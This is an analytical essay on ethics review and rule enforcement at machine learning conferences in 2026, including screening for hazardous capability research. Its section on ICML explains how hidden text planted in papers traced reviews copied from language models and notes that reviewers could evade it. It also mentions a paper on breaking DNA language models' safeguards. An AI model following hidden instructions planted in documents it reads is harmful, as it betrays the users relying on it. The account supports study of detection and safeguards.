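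Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the category of the concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, without showing the old reviews or scores to its reviewers and area chairs. It would not have to accept the first conference's judgement. Reviewers flag papers inconsistently, so without disclosure a valid concern could be lost if the next committee missed it.

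The extra work would be considerable. If three quarters of the papers flagged at ICLR 2026 were rejected or withdrawn, the same share as in the whole study, other conferences would receive about 820 flagged papers from ICLR alone. These resubmissions would be spread over several conferences, but each conference would also receive papers flagged at the others.

*Perspectives on Medical Education* already lets authors submit a manuscript that another journal has rejected, together with the earlier reviews and a table of their responses. According to *Evaluating alternative systems of peer review*, publishers including the *British Medical Journal* share reviews of rejected manuscripts among their own journals. Sharing reviews can get authors a decision sooner, but declaring an ethics flag would not, so some authors would not declare it. A conference could check a declaration against ICLR's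 public records, but for papers rejected by NeurIPS or ICML it would need those organisers' cooperation.

Authors may also object that a mistaken flag would hurt their paper's chances at later conferences. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* reports that more than half of the authors who avoid open conferences mention resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to judge a paper more harshly if they know that another conference rejected it. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews. Confidential disclosure would reduce the problem but not remove it. If a paper receives an ethics review although none of its current reviewers flagged it, those reviewers can guess that somebody flagged it before. Organisers could disguise these cases by also sending some randomly chosen papers to ethics review.

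### Reviewing plans before the experiments

The researchers also propose an early ethics review, which authors would have to complete before submitting a full paper. Ethics reviewers could then question the data collection or the experimental design while changes are still easy to make. For example, a team that learns early that it needs consent can ask for it before collecting data, rather than risk having to redo a finished dataset.

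If each of ICLR's 19,525 submissions in 2026 had needed one early review of its plan, and each volunteer had read five plans, the conference would have needed about 3,900 ethics reviewers. That is six times as many as NeurIPS had in 2025, and the estimate excludes plans that never become papers. A conference could limit the requirement to studies with human subjects or sensitive data, but it would then rely on authors to recognise that their project qualified.

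Researchers could reasonably object that they often do not know what they will build. Projects change direction when an experiment fails, and a team may choose a conference only weeks before the deadline. Some would run the experiments first and write the plan afterwards, which an ethics reviewer would struggle to detect. Early review is therefore more useful for studies whose risks are clear from the design, such as those that collect medical records, than for studies whose risks depend on how well a new method works.

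### Matching reviewers to papers

Finally, Nishi and colleagues propose matching reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, so that authors take their criticism more seriously. Organisers would need to recruit more specialists and spend time assigning them, and few ethics reviewers have expertise in areas such as law. Specialists may also be too forgiving of practices that are normal in their own field, as some ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 were.

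The interviews give this proposal limited support. One author complained that computer scientists had focused on a single aspect of the work and missed the larger picture. Reviewers better matched to the paper might have avoided this. Another author was annoyed by a reviewer who repeated an objection to text that had already been removed, a mistake that a reviewer from any field could avoid by reading the new version.

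## How conferences enforced other rules in 2026

For 2020 and 2021, NeurIPS reported rejecting five papers on ethical grounds and one more partly on those grounds. In 2026, ICML and one NeurIPS track desk-rejected 675 papers over the misuse of language models. Organisers are willing to reject many papers when they have a definite rule and software can do most of the checking. They met more resistance when researchers doubted the software or objected to the rule itself, as they did to a NeurIPS rule on US sanctions.

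### ICML's ban on language models in reviewing

Every paper submitted to ICML must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", a qualified author who reviews other people's submissions. In 2026 each reviewer worked under one of the two policies from ICML's randomised trial, either the ban on language models or the permissive policy. According to Agarwal and colleagues, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned reviewers that they could lose all their own submissions if they broke their assigned policy.

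The organisers enforced the ban by adding hidden text to the file of each paper. If a reviewer gave the file to a language model and copied the answer, the review would probably contain a trace that the organisers could search for. The trace varied from paper to paper, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write it by coincidence. They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who were subject to the ban. A person then checked each one, partly to make sure that the reviewer was not reporting the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one wrong accusation at one in 10,000.

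The organisers deleted all 795 reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers whose reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that these papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but corrected the number to 398 on 26 March. The other 108 had also broken the ban but were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may have known nothing about the offending reviews.

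ICML caught only some of the offenders. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers could easily get around the check, and that it was public knowledge for almost all of the review period. Between about 3,200 and 11,600 main-track reviewers worked under the ban, depending on how ICML assigned the 8,387 who had accepted either policy. ICML therefore caught between 4% and 16% of them, while 22.5% of those who answered the later survey admitted to using a model. The respondents may not be typical, but Kim and colleagues report that an automatic detector classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written.

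The permissive policy was harder to enforce. It let reviewers give a paper to a language model but not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. A trace in a review can show that the reviewer gave the paper to a model, but not what they asked it to do. ICML took no action under this policy, although 36.5% of the surveyed reviewers who worked under it reported at least one forbidden use. Kim and colleagues found that breaches of both policies often came from workload pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed.

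### Reactions to hidden text

Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the effort (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Shah led the effort and so is not neutral, but the claim is plausible because authors resent careless reviews and the reviewers under the ban had agreed to it.

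The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* mocked the organisers for checking every case by hand and predicted that reviewers would look for the hidden text the following year. A critic quoted in *Major conference catches illicit AI use* expected the penalties to demotivate reviewers and drive them away from policies that ban language models.

Later in 2026, NeurIPS hid text in papers to catch reviewers who uploaded them to chatbots, which its confidentiality rules forbid. Some reviewers mistook the text for prompt injection by the authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, told The Transmitter that he had initially rejected a paper for this reason, and changed his mind when he found hidden text in a second one. He worried that other reviewers might not realise their mistake. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers.

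### AI-written position papers at NeurIPS

Position papers argue for what the field should do, usually without new technical results. NeurIPS reviews them in a separate track, and for 2026 the track's chairs required authors to write them substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

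NeurIPS (2026) published the chairs' reasons. The chairs wrote that AI-written text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and reviewers then have to check what the authors did not. When the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit. The chairs accepted that some authors check every line a model writes, but said that a reader cannot tell these authors from careless ones.

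They checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a paper into passages and reports what share of them contains AI-generated text. With the detector's default settings, 28.2% of the 969 submissions scored 100%. The chairs thought this might overstate the problem, because one AI-written sentence could affect the result for a passage of about 300 words. They switched to passages of about 100 words and set these thresholds:

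| Share of passages classed as AI-generated | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers or had another desk-rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors had denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The chairs therefore rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the track's submissions, and ruled out appeals under standard circumstances. For the other 123, authors had until 15 June to submit a version history that showed their own draft, the AI's edits and their later checks. The chairs put the burden of proof on authors because they did not think the research community should have to tell responsible AI use from irresponsible use. But authors who had kept no earlier versions would struggle to prove their innocence.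 If none of the 123 succeeded, the track would lose 31% of its submissions.

The further conditions made some outcomes hard to defend. Authors could normally submit evidence if their paper scored 85%, but not if one of them had another desk-rejected paper. Submitting several solo papers also counted against an author, although the AI policy did not forbid it.

### How accurate the detector was

The chairs cited internal and external audits that put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly accused paper in 969. They also ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more. This is good evidence that the detector rarely flags purely human writing as machine-written.

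Edited text is a harder case. The chairs took ten passages from the FAccT papers and had a language model change them in various ways. The detector flagged none of the permissible edits, but with only ten passages, the true error rate for a given kind of edit could be as high as about 26%. A paper could be rejected only if most of its passages looked AI-written, so a few scattered errors would not have been enough. The remaining risk was that the detector would make the same error throughout a paper, for example because the whole paper had been edited in the same way.

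Kim and colleagues cite a study that tested five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human-written text as AI-written after a language model had polished it. According to the study, even low error rates could lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference.

One rejected researcher argued that the detector was uncalibrated and produced too many false positives for such decisions. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, the researcher ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%. The highest would have exceeded the 50% threshold for authors who denied using AI. The comparison is imperfect, because the chairs may have used AI properly in those papers, and the researcher may not have chosen the shorter passages. Still, it shows why authors with no right of appeal would distrust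 a score they cannot examine.

### The sanctions rule that NeurIPS withdrew

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released a main-track handbook that appeared to exclude researchers at any institution under US sanctions. The foundation that runs the conference is based in California. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that US law treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, which the foundation may not provide to anyone on the list of Specially Designated Nationals. The US Treasury often uses this list against militants and drug traffickers, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters.

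The handbook linked to a search tool that covered a much broader set of restrictions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that these would have extended the ban to companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The handbook's wording seems to have been narrower. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a clause from the original version that mentions only Specially Designated Nationals.

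Chinese researchers objected within days. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation called on them to stop submitting to NeurIPS and working for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, said it would stop funding travel to the conference and would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers in its evaluations. At least six scholars publicly declined to serve as area chairs, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). Some researchers outside China also protested, including Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who refused to review for NeurIPS, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

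NeurIPS reversed course on 27 March, hours after CAST's announcement. It apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The narrower clause that Global Times quotes is consistent with this explanation. NeurIPS corrected the link and clarified the text, but it still excludes Specially Designated Nationals and anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with them.

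The reversal did not end the boycott. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept its position. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers. The conference had good reason to take the protests seriously, since China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS the year before.

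### Comparison with ethics flags

| Rule | Clarity | Cost of checking | Papers rejected | Researchers' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML's ban on language models in reviewing | High | Low: a software search and 795 short human checks | 497 | Strong support, according to the organisers, with some criticism |
| NeurIPS's limit on AI-written position papers | Medium: copy-editing is allowed, but its boundary is vague | Low for the detector, higher for the evidence from 123 papers | 178, with 123 more at risk | Complaints about accuracy |
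| NeurIPS's broader sanctions rule | Low: the text and the link disagreed | Low: comparing affiliations with a list | None, because NeurIPS withdrew it before the deadline | A boycott |
| NeurIPS's ethics flags | Low for most harms to society | High: volunteers have to read each paper | Five in 2020 and 2021, plus one partly on ethical grounds | Authors often agree with the advice |

ICML checked 795 suspicious reviews, a number comparable to the 958 papers that NeurIPS reviewers flagged for ethics in 2024. But each check concerned a few words in a short review, while an ethics reviewer has to understand a whole paper and imagine how people might use it. NeurIPS depends on volunteers for ethics review, and was still asking for more in the June newsletter that announced the position paper rejections (NeurIPS, 2026).

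Researchers also have less reason to push for enforcement of ethics rules. When a reviewer copies from a chatbot, the victims are other authors at the conference, who benefit from enforcement and can complain. A dangerous paper may harm people who have never heard of the conference. The sanctions dispute shows how much pressure researchers can exert when a rule affects them, and program chairs might face similar protests if they rejected popular research as too dangerous.

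Some ethics rules are nearly as easy to check as ICML's ban. Organisers can use software to search papers for the name of a withdrawn dataset, as NeurIPS did in 2021, and authors can prove that they had a review board's approval. The events of 2026 suggest that program chairs could reject more papers for breaking such rules if they wanted to.

The comparison is much weaker for dangerous results. Whether a reviewer pasted a paper into a language model is a fact about the past, and ICML had created its own evidence of it. The position paper chairs had a less certain test, but they could try it on papers written before ChatGPT and on papers they knew a model had written. An expert judging what a result could be used for has to consider who might want it, what skills and equipment they would need, and how much they could already learn elsewhere. Experts can agree on every fact in a paper and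 still disagree about the danger, so organisers would have no settled answers for measuring a detector's errors.

ICML's enforcement could also work even if it missed most offenders, since punishing some may deter others. Deterrence does little when authors do not realise their result is dangerous, and one missed paper may be enough to spread a dangerous method.

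## Whether ethics review could keep out hazardous capability results

Ethics reviewers have mostly dealt with consent, privacy, bias and surveillance. Hazardous capability results are a harder problem. These are findings, methods, models or datasets that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A conference could keep such a result from spreading only if five things were true:

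1. Somebody notices the paper among thousands of others.
2. A person who knows the subject judges how dangerous it is.
3. The program chairs have a rule against publishing it and are willing to apply that rule.
4. The authors have not already made the result public.
5. No other outlet will publish it.

A conference that managed only the first three could keep the paper out of its proceedings, but anyone could still find the result elsewhere.

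### Ten hazardous papers among 25,000

Suppose a conference receives 25,000 submissions, roughly as many as ICML did in 2026, and ten of them contain hazardous results, though nobody knows the real number. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time. If each hazardous paper had a 13% chance of being flagged, reviewers would flag about one of the ten on average, with a 25% chance of flagging none.

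The 13% is only a stand-in for how often reviewers would notice a hazard. It covers every kind of ethical concern, including mistaken ones, and its margin of error is so wide that the expected number of papers could be from less than one to three or four. Reviewers would probably notice the hazard more often in a paper with a dangerous virus in its title than in one on a general method for designing molecules, where they would have to think of the misuse themselves.

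Some conferences give reviewers little help in identifying hazardous results. FAccT (2026) includes "dangerous materials and practices" and warfare in its list of concerns for reviewers, while ICML has no such category and mentions weapons only as an example. ICML requires an impact statement in every paper, but its call for papers offers a standard text that authors can copy, which says that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." The text is meant for work whose consequences are already well established, and ICML warns authors that their statement will be visible if somebody flags the paper. Authors who have overlooked a danger will still use the text in good faith, so it won't alert reviewers to the danger.

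Area chairs can also raise flags, but many are short of time. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao (2026) reported receiving 16 papers, substantially more than at any earlier conference, and having to take time from daily work and weekends to handle them.

ICML used software in 2026 to catch reviewers who had copied from language models, and organisers could try something similar here. A language model could read every submission and pick out those that an expert should see. The results would depend on two error rates:

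| Assumed performance of the filter | Hazardous papers found | Harmless papers picked out | Papers for experts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly picks out 1% | 9 or 10 | 250 | about 260 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly picks out 1% | 5 | 250 | about 255 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly picks out 5% | 9 or 10 | 1,250 | about 1,260 |

If the filter caught 95% of the hazardous papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, experts would have to read about half as many papers as the 502 that NeurIPS reviewers flagged in 2023. With two experts per paper and five papers per expert, the conference would need 104 experts. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, so the number of readers need not be an obstacle. However, the workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of the other papers, experts would have more to read than NeurIPS reviewers flagged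 in 2024.

These rates are assumptions too, and a real filter might do much worse. The language model that commented on authors' checklists at NeurIPS 2024 found something to criticise in every submission. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate would have to be far more selective. To measure its errors, organisers would need a collection of papers that experts agreed were hazardous, which would itself be useful to attackers. Authors could also get past the filter by describing their method in blander terms.

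False alarms would also affect some researchers more than others. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists the 38 papers accepted for a one-day meeting on making biological AI models safer. Many of their titles mention pathogens, toxins or bioweapons. A filter that looked for these subjects would probably flag most of the papers, including those about safeguards. If researchers submitted such papers to the main conference, those working on safeguards would face more delays and questions than anyone else.

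### Who could judge the danger

Even with a good filter, more than 95% of the papers that reached the experts would be harmless. If the experts wrongly judged one in twenty of these to be hazardous, they would recommend rejecting 12 or 13 harmless papers, which is more than the number of hazardous papers they received. One in twenty is a modest error rate for such a task, given that the ethics reviewers of 2021 disagreed on a quarter of the papers they read in pairs.

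Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, approached the decision by comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Estimating the help to attackers involves judging whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Some papers may contain everything an attacker needs, while others may be useless without expensive equipment and years of training.

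Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone". Who these people are depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea helps highly capable groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights, the numbers that a finished model runs on, help people who cannot afford to train a model. An expert should therefore judge the paper, the code and the weights separately, and may find that only one of them is dangerous.

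Defenders might also have known about the problem already. If not, the benefit of telling them depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one is possible, and how expensive it would be to deploy everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe cautioned against considering only the most capable attackers. A state may well not need a published paper, but many smaller groups have less access to talent and computing power.

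A machine learning reviewer could answer only some of these questions. For a model that proposes new toxins, the reviewer could say how accurate it seems and how much computing it needs. A chemist would have to judge whether an amateur could make the substances, and a public health expert would have to judge whether doctors could detect and treat the poisoning.

Conferences have not recruited ethics reviewers to assess hazardous capability results. The seven kinds of expertise Luccioni and colleagues listed for NeurIPS 2022 included privacy and security, with consent as the example, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks. NeurIPS has since given its reviewers a separate box for safety and security, which helps them raise a concern but does not ensure that anyone qualified is available to assess it.

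Recruiting about a hundred specialists seems possible. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, suggested a database of AI researchers, ethicists and experts from other fields who could assess risks. It pointed out that conferences do not usually pay reviewers, and that employers outside research may not count reviewing as part of the job. Researchers who published at the 2025 biosecurity workshop would be obvious candidates, but they also write many of the papers that a filter would pick out, so organisers would have to keep them from reviewing work by their competitors and collaborators.

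### What the program chairs could do

Program chairs at ICML and NeurIPS may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, but neither conference defines an extreme case. NeurIPS uses the standard of a gross violation in its call for ethics reviewers. That standard suits cases where a team mistreated its participants, but it fits hazardous results badly. Researchers can get approval for their study, treat everybody fairly, disclose the danger in their paper and still describe a method that nobody should publish. To keep the method out, the chairs would have to reject a paper by researchers who had done nothing wrong, under a process that organisers have described as educational, not punitive.

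A usable rule would have to depend on the result rather than the researchers' conduct. Partnership on AI suggested sorting research into risk levels, similar to the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling germs. A paper might belong in a higher level if it makes some activity vastly more scalable, departs radically from common model designs or makes a significant advance in a contentious area. Partnership on AI meant these criteria as reasons for closer scrutiny and said that such research was not necessarily a problem. They would be far too broad as grounds for rejection, because many of a conference's best papers make something more scalable.

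Researchers would also have to accept the rule. The organisers of the AI for Peace Workshop at ICLR complained that the main machine learning conferences had no formal spaces where researchers could discuss the weaponization of their work. Without such a discussion, program chairs who wrote a rule would be guessing at what researchers would accept. In NeurIPS's 2026 sanctions dispute, researchers quickly organised against a rule they rejected.

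The chairs could also publish a paper in a safer form. For papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept, Partnership on AI recommended a separate review by experts from several disciplines. These experts could propose cutting parts of the paper, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. ACL Rolling Review similarly expects its ethics reviewers to suggest a remedy for every issue they raise. This works well when the danger lies in an appendix or a model file, but not when it lies in the central idea, because removing that would leave nothing to publish.

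ICML's publication rules for 2026 would make it less effective to cut hazardous material from a paper after submission. For the first time, ICML publishes the originally submitted version of every accepted paper next to the final one, along with its supplementary material and reviews. If the chairs accepted a paper on condition that it omit a dangerous procedure, readers could still find the procedure in the original. The chairs could presumably make an exception, but the call for papers does not provide for one.

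Rejecting a paper may not keep its results secret either, since NeurIPS and ICML let authors publish their rejected papers on OpenReview and ICLR publishes all of its own. To enforce a ban on hazardous results, these conferences would first have to stop publishing rejected papers that contain them.

### Papers that are already public

Like NeurIPS, ICML allowed preprints in 2026. Authors could also give talks about their work while it was under review. Both conferences restrict how authors may advertise a paper during review, but they do so to keep reviewing fair and anonymous, not to stop the content from spreading.

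An ethics reviewer might not know that a hazardous paper is already public. NeurIPS instructs its reviewers not to look for preprints, because preprints could reveal who the authors are. An organiser who is allowed to know the authors' names would have to search for the paper and tell the ethics reviewer the result.

A conference ban on preprints would delay thousands of harmless papers to hold back a few. NeurIPS allows preprints partly so that authors can prove when they had an idea, and few authors in a fast-moving field would give that up. A narrower rule could require authors who believe their result is hazardous to delay posting it and ask the organisers for an early opinion. This would work only for authors who recognise the danger and are willing to accept the delay.

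Ethics review can still influence what a team releases after its paper is online. Authors often release less with the preprint than they could, and NeurIPS strongly encourages them to submit code and data with the final version where appropriate. An expert could advise the team to withhold the code or trained model. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this would do little against skilled attackers, who can work from the text, but it could stop people who need the finished tool.

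### Other places to publish

Authors can take a refused paper to another conference, a journal or a workshop. The next committee might never learn about the refusal unless authors had to declare earlier flags, as Nishi and colleagues proposed.

Conferences already have ways to warn each other about people who break the rules. ICML collects the names of people it has found to have violated its ethics standards and may give the list to other conferences or journals on request. NeurIPS may share the identities of offenders with its sister conferences. Organisers could set up a similar channel for hazardous results. They would have to limit who could read it and keep it separate from the list of offenders, because discovering something dangerous is not misconduct.

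An outside body could advise all the conferences. Partnership on AI pointed to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on biological research that could also be used to make weapons and has advised on whether to publish particular studies. If several conferences followed the same advice, authors would have less reason to resubmit a rejected paper to another conference. But the US board has no authority over other countries, so AI research would need equivalent bodies elsewhere.

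Even if conferences acted together, they would not control what companies publish. Companies often report what their models can do in biology or hacking in their own safety documents, without submitting them for peer review. They also release models, code and blog posts directly. Even effective ethics review would therefore miss some of the most capable systems.

Each of the five conditions reduces the number of hazardous results a conference could hold back. Suppose again that a filter catches 95% of the ten hazardous papers, and that experts recognise the danger in 80% of those. The chairs reject 80% of the papers the experts warn them about. Half of the rejected papers are not yet public, and half of those find no other outlet. The conference would then keep one or two of the ten results from spreading. If it relied on reviewers' flags instead of the filter, and these caught 13% of the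 hazardous papers, it would stop about one result every five years.

The last four rates are guesses, and the final one is probably generous, because authors can post a rejected paper online. Better experts and stricter chairs would not help much. Even if they made no mistakes, the conference would stop only two or three of the ten results, because the others would already be public or would appear elsewhere.

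### What withholding details has achieved

Researchers have sometimes held back part of a result. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the trained weights of the larger versions, because people could have used them to mass-produce fake product reviews or fake news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

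Two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same and that releasing only part of the work was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find a software flaw often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. The replication is good evidence that withholding weights gains little time once others know the method and can afford the training. It is weaker evidence against withholding the method, which a conference paper is meant to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, though very few could have had the original insight.

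A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes disinformation, so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team published the dataset and the code for building the model, but for several months researchers had to request the larger model's weights by email. After that, anyone could download them. Requiring an email request is a light form of vetting, more likely to stop a casual misuser than a determined one.

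The Grover team also found that when it used a detector to remove the articles easiest to recognise as machine-written, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of these filtered articles. An attacker with access to the detector could filter disinformation in the same way before spreading it. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make the detector freely available, although it was the team's most useful tool for defenders.

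In biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended removing parts of research on the H5N1 bird flu virus before publication. It reversed its recommendation after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript, so it is unknown whether the researchers and the journals would have complied. Partnership on AI cited this as a reason to doubt how much an advisory board can achieve.

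These examples come from text generation and virology. Ethics reviewers at machine learning conferences have recommended milder forms of withholding, such as removing the example attack from the NeurIPS 2021 paper on stealing models. Authors sometimes add warnings, which prepare readers for harmful content but don't withhold any of it. The compiler of the list for the *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* noted that abstracts carried a bold red disclaimer about such content.

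Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model rather than from the paper. The workshop's oral presentations included a paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, whose title claims that filtering the training data builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into language models that anyone can download. Banerjee and colleagues presented a method for erasing dangerous concepts from models that generate biological designs. If such techniques are reliable, authors could publish how they built a system and still release a version that is of little use to an attacker. Conferences could then require this kind of protection for acceptance, which is much closer to what ethics reviewers already do than banning papers.

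### The case for refusing hazardous results

Much AI work appears outside conferences, but Partnership on AI still considered them a key place to influence how people do research, because conference papers matter so much to careers. If researchers knew that NeurIPS would not accept hazardous results, some would choose another project, especially students who need publications to start a career. Preprints do not undermine this effect, because it does not depend on keeping finished papers secret.

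Authors have also been willing to change their papers to get them accepted. They did so after conditional acceptances at NeurIPS and ACL in 2021, though most of the reported changes were modest. They would probably resist more if a condition removed their main result, but many might agree to keep the code private or add safeguards to a model.

The security argument for publishing hazardous results depends on whether defenders can use them. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that AI researchers who defended full openness had borrowed much of their reasoning from computer security, where publication often helps defenders. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet, and attackers may well have found the flaw on their own. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to imitate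 the head of a company on the telephone. People cannot simply stop trusting familiar voices, and checking every call for synthetic speech could require surveillance and raise false alarms about genuine calls.

There is almost no defence against some technologies. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to promote misuse than to prevent it. They called their analysis preliminary and based it largely on text generators, which are very different from biological weapons. But the reasoning applies more strongly to biology, where a mistake could kill many people and a defence may take years to develop.

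The case for refusing to publish hazardous results is less clear for cyberattacks. A new method for finding flaws in software also helps the people who maintain it, because they can fix what they find. Attackers could still benefit more than defenders if the method found flaws faster than programmers could repair them, or if many users were slow to install the repairs. A conference would have to judge such papers one at a time, and a blanket refusal would probably do more harm in computer security than in biology.

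A common objection is that refusing a paper achieves nothing because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. Some ethics reviewers reasoned in a similar way in 2021 when they declined to hold a widespread problem against a single paper. The reply works better for a conference than for a lone author, because program chairs set a rule for thousands of people. But other outlets might not follow that rule, so a conference acting alone could lose the paper without preventing the harm.

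### The case against

Defenders need to know how attacks work. At the 2025 workshop, a paper on breaking the safeguards of DNA language models was one of the six oral presentations, alongside papers on building such safeguards. A developer who reads it can test whether a model has the same weakness. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made this argument about text generators. He at first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought the models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model later in 2019, he acknowledged the dangers but said they called for more openness, to give researchers the tools to expose misuse and guard against it.

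The strength of this argument depends on who the defenders are. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers, who could probably make the discovery themselves. Telling such a company privately would give it most of the benefit of publication without informing attackers. Private warnings help less when the defenders are thousands of hospitals or the developers of small open models, because nobody can tell all of them and keep the result secret.

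Rejecting a paper also loses its benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress out of their analysis, and said that these could outweigh the harm even where publication helps attackers more than defenders. A model that proposes toxins may also help chemists recognise harmful side effects in new medicines. A panel of only security experts would tend to undervalue such benefits.

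Authors might respond to strict screening by hiding risks. Partnership on AI warned conferences not to judge a paper only by the dangers its authors admit, since authors would then understate them. It also feared that authors would play down the importance of their results if more important papers received closer scrutiny. Experts would therefore have to look for dangers independently, which takes longer than reading a statement. If a conference advertised its screening, readers might also take acceptance as proof that a paper was safe, even if the experts had missed something.

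Some research would move to places with less oversight. A university group might publish with a company, or skip peer review and post its work online, where no ethics reviewer would suggest a safeguard. Open publication also lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, and makes it easier to hold them accountable. The harm from this shift would be small if conferences refused only a handful of papers a year, but it would grow quickly if researchers came to expect unpredictable decisions about any work in biology or security.

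A flag meant to contain a hazardous paper could also draw attention to it. Partnership on AI worried that a thorough discussion of misuse might give attackers a "roadmap", and suggested that conferences require the discussion for review but cut the dangerous parts before publication. NeurIPS lowers the risk of drawing attention to flagged papers by not labelling them publicly. At ICLR, somebody looking for dangerous methods could search the public reviews for flags, as Nishi and colleagues did, then read the reviewers' explanations and open the papers. ICLR could keep flags about hazardous results private, but it would also have to withhold the papers, at least until an expert had read them.
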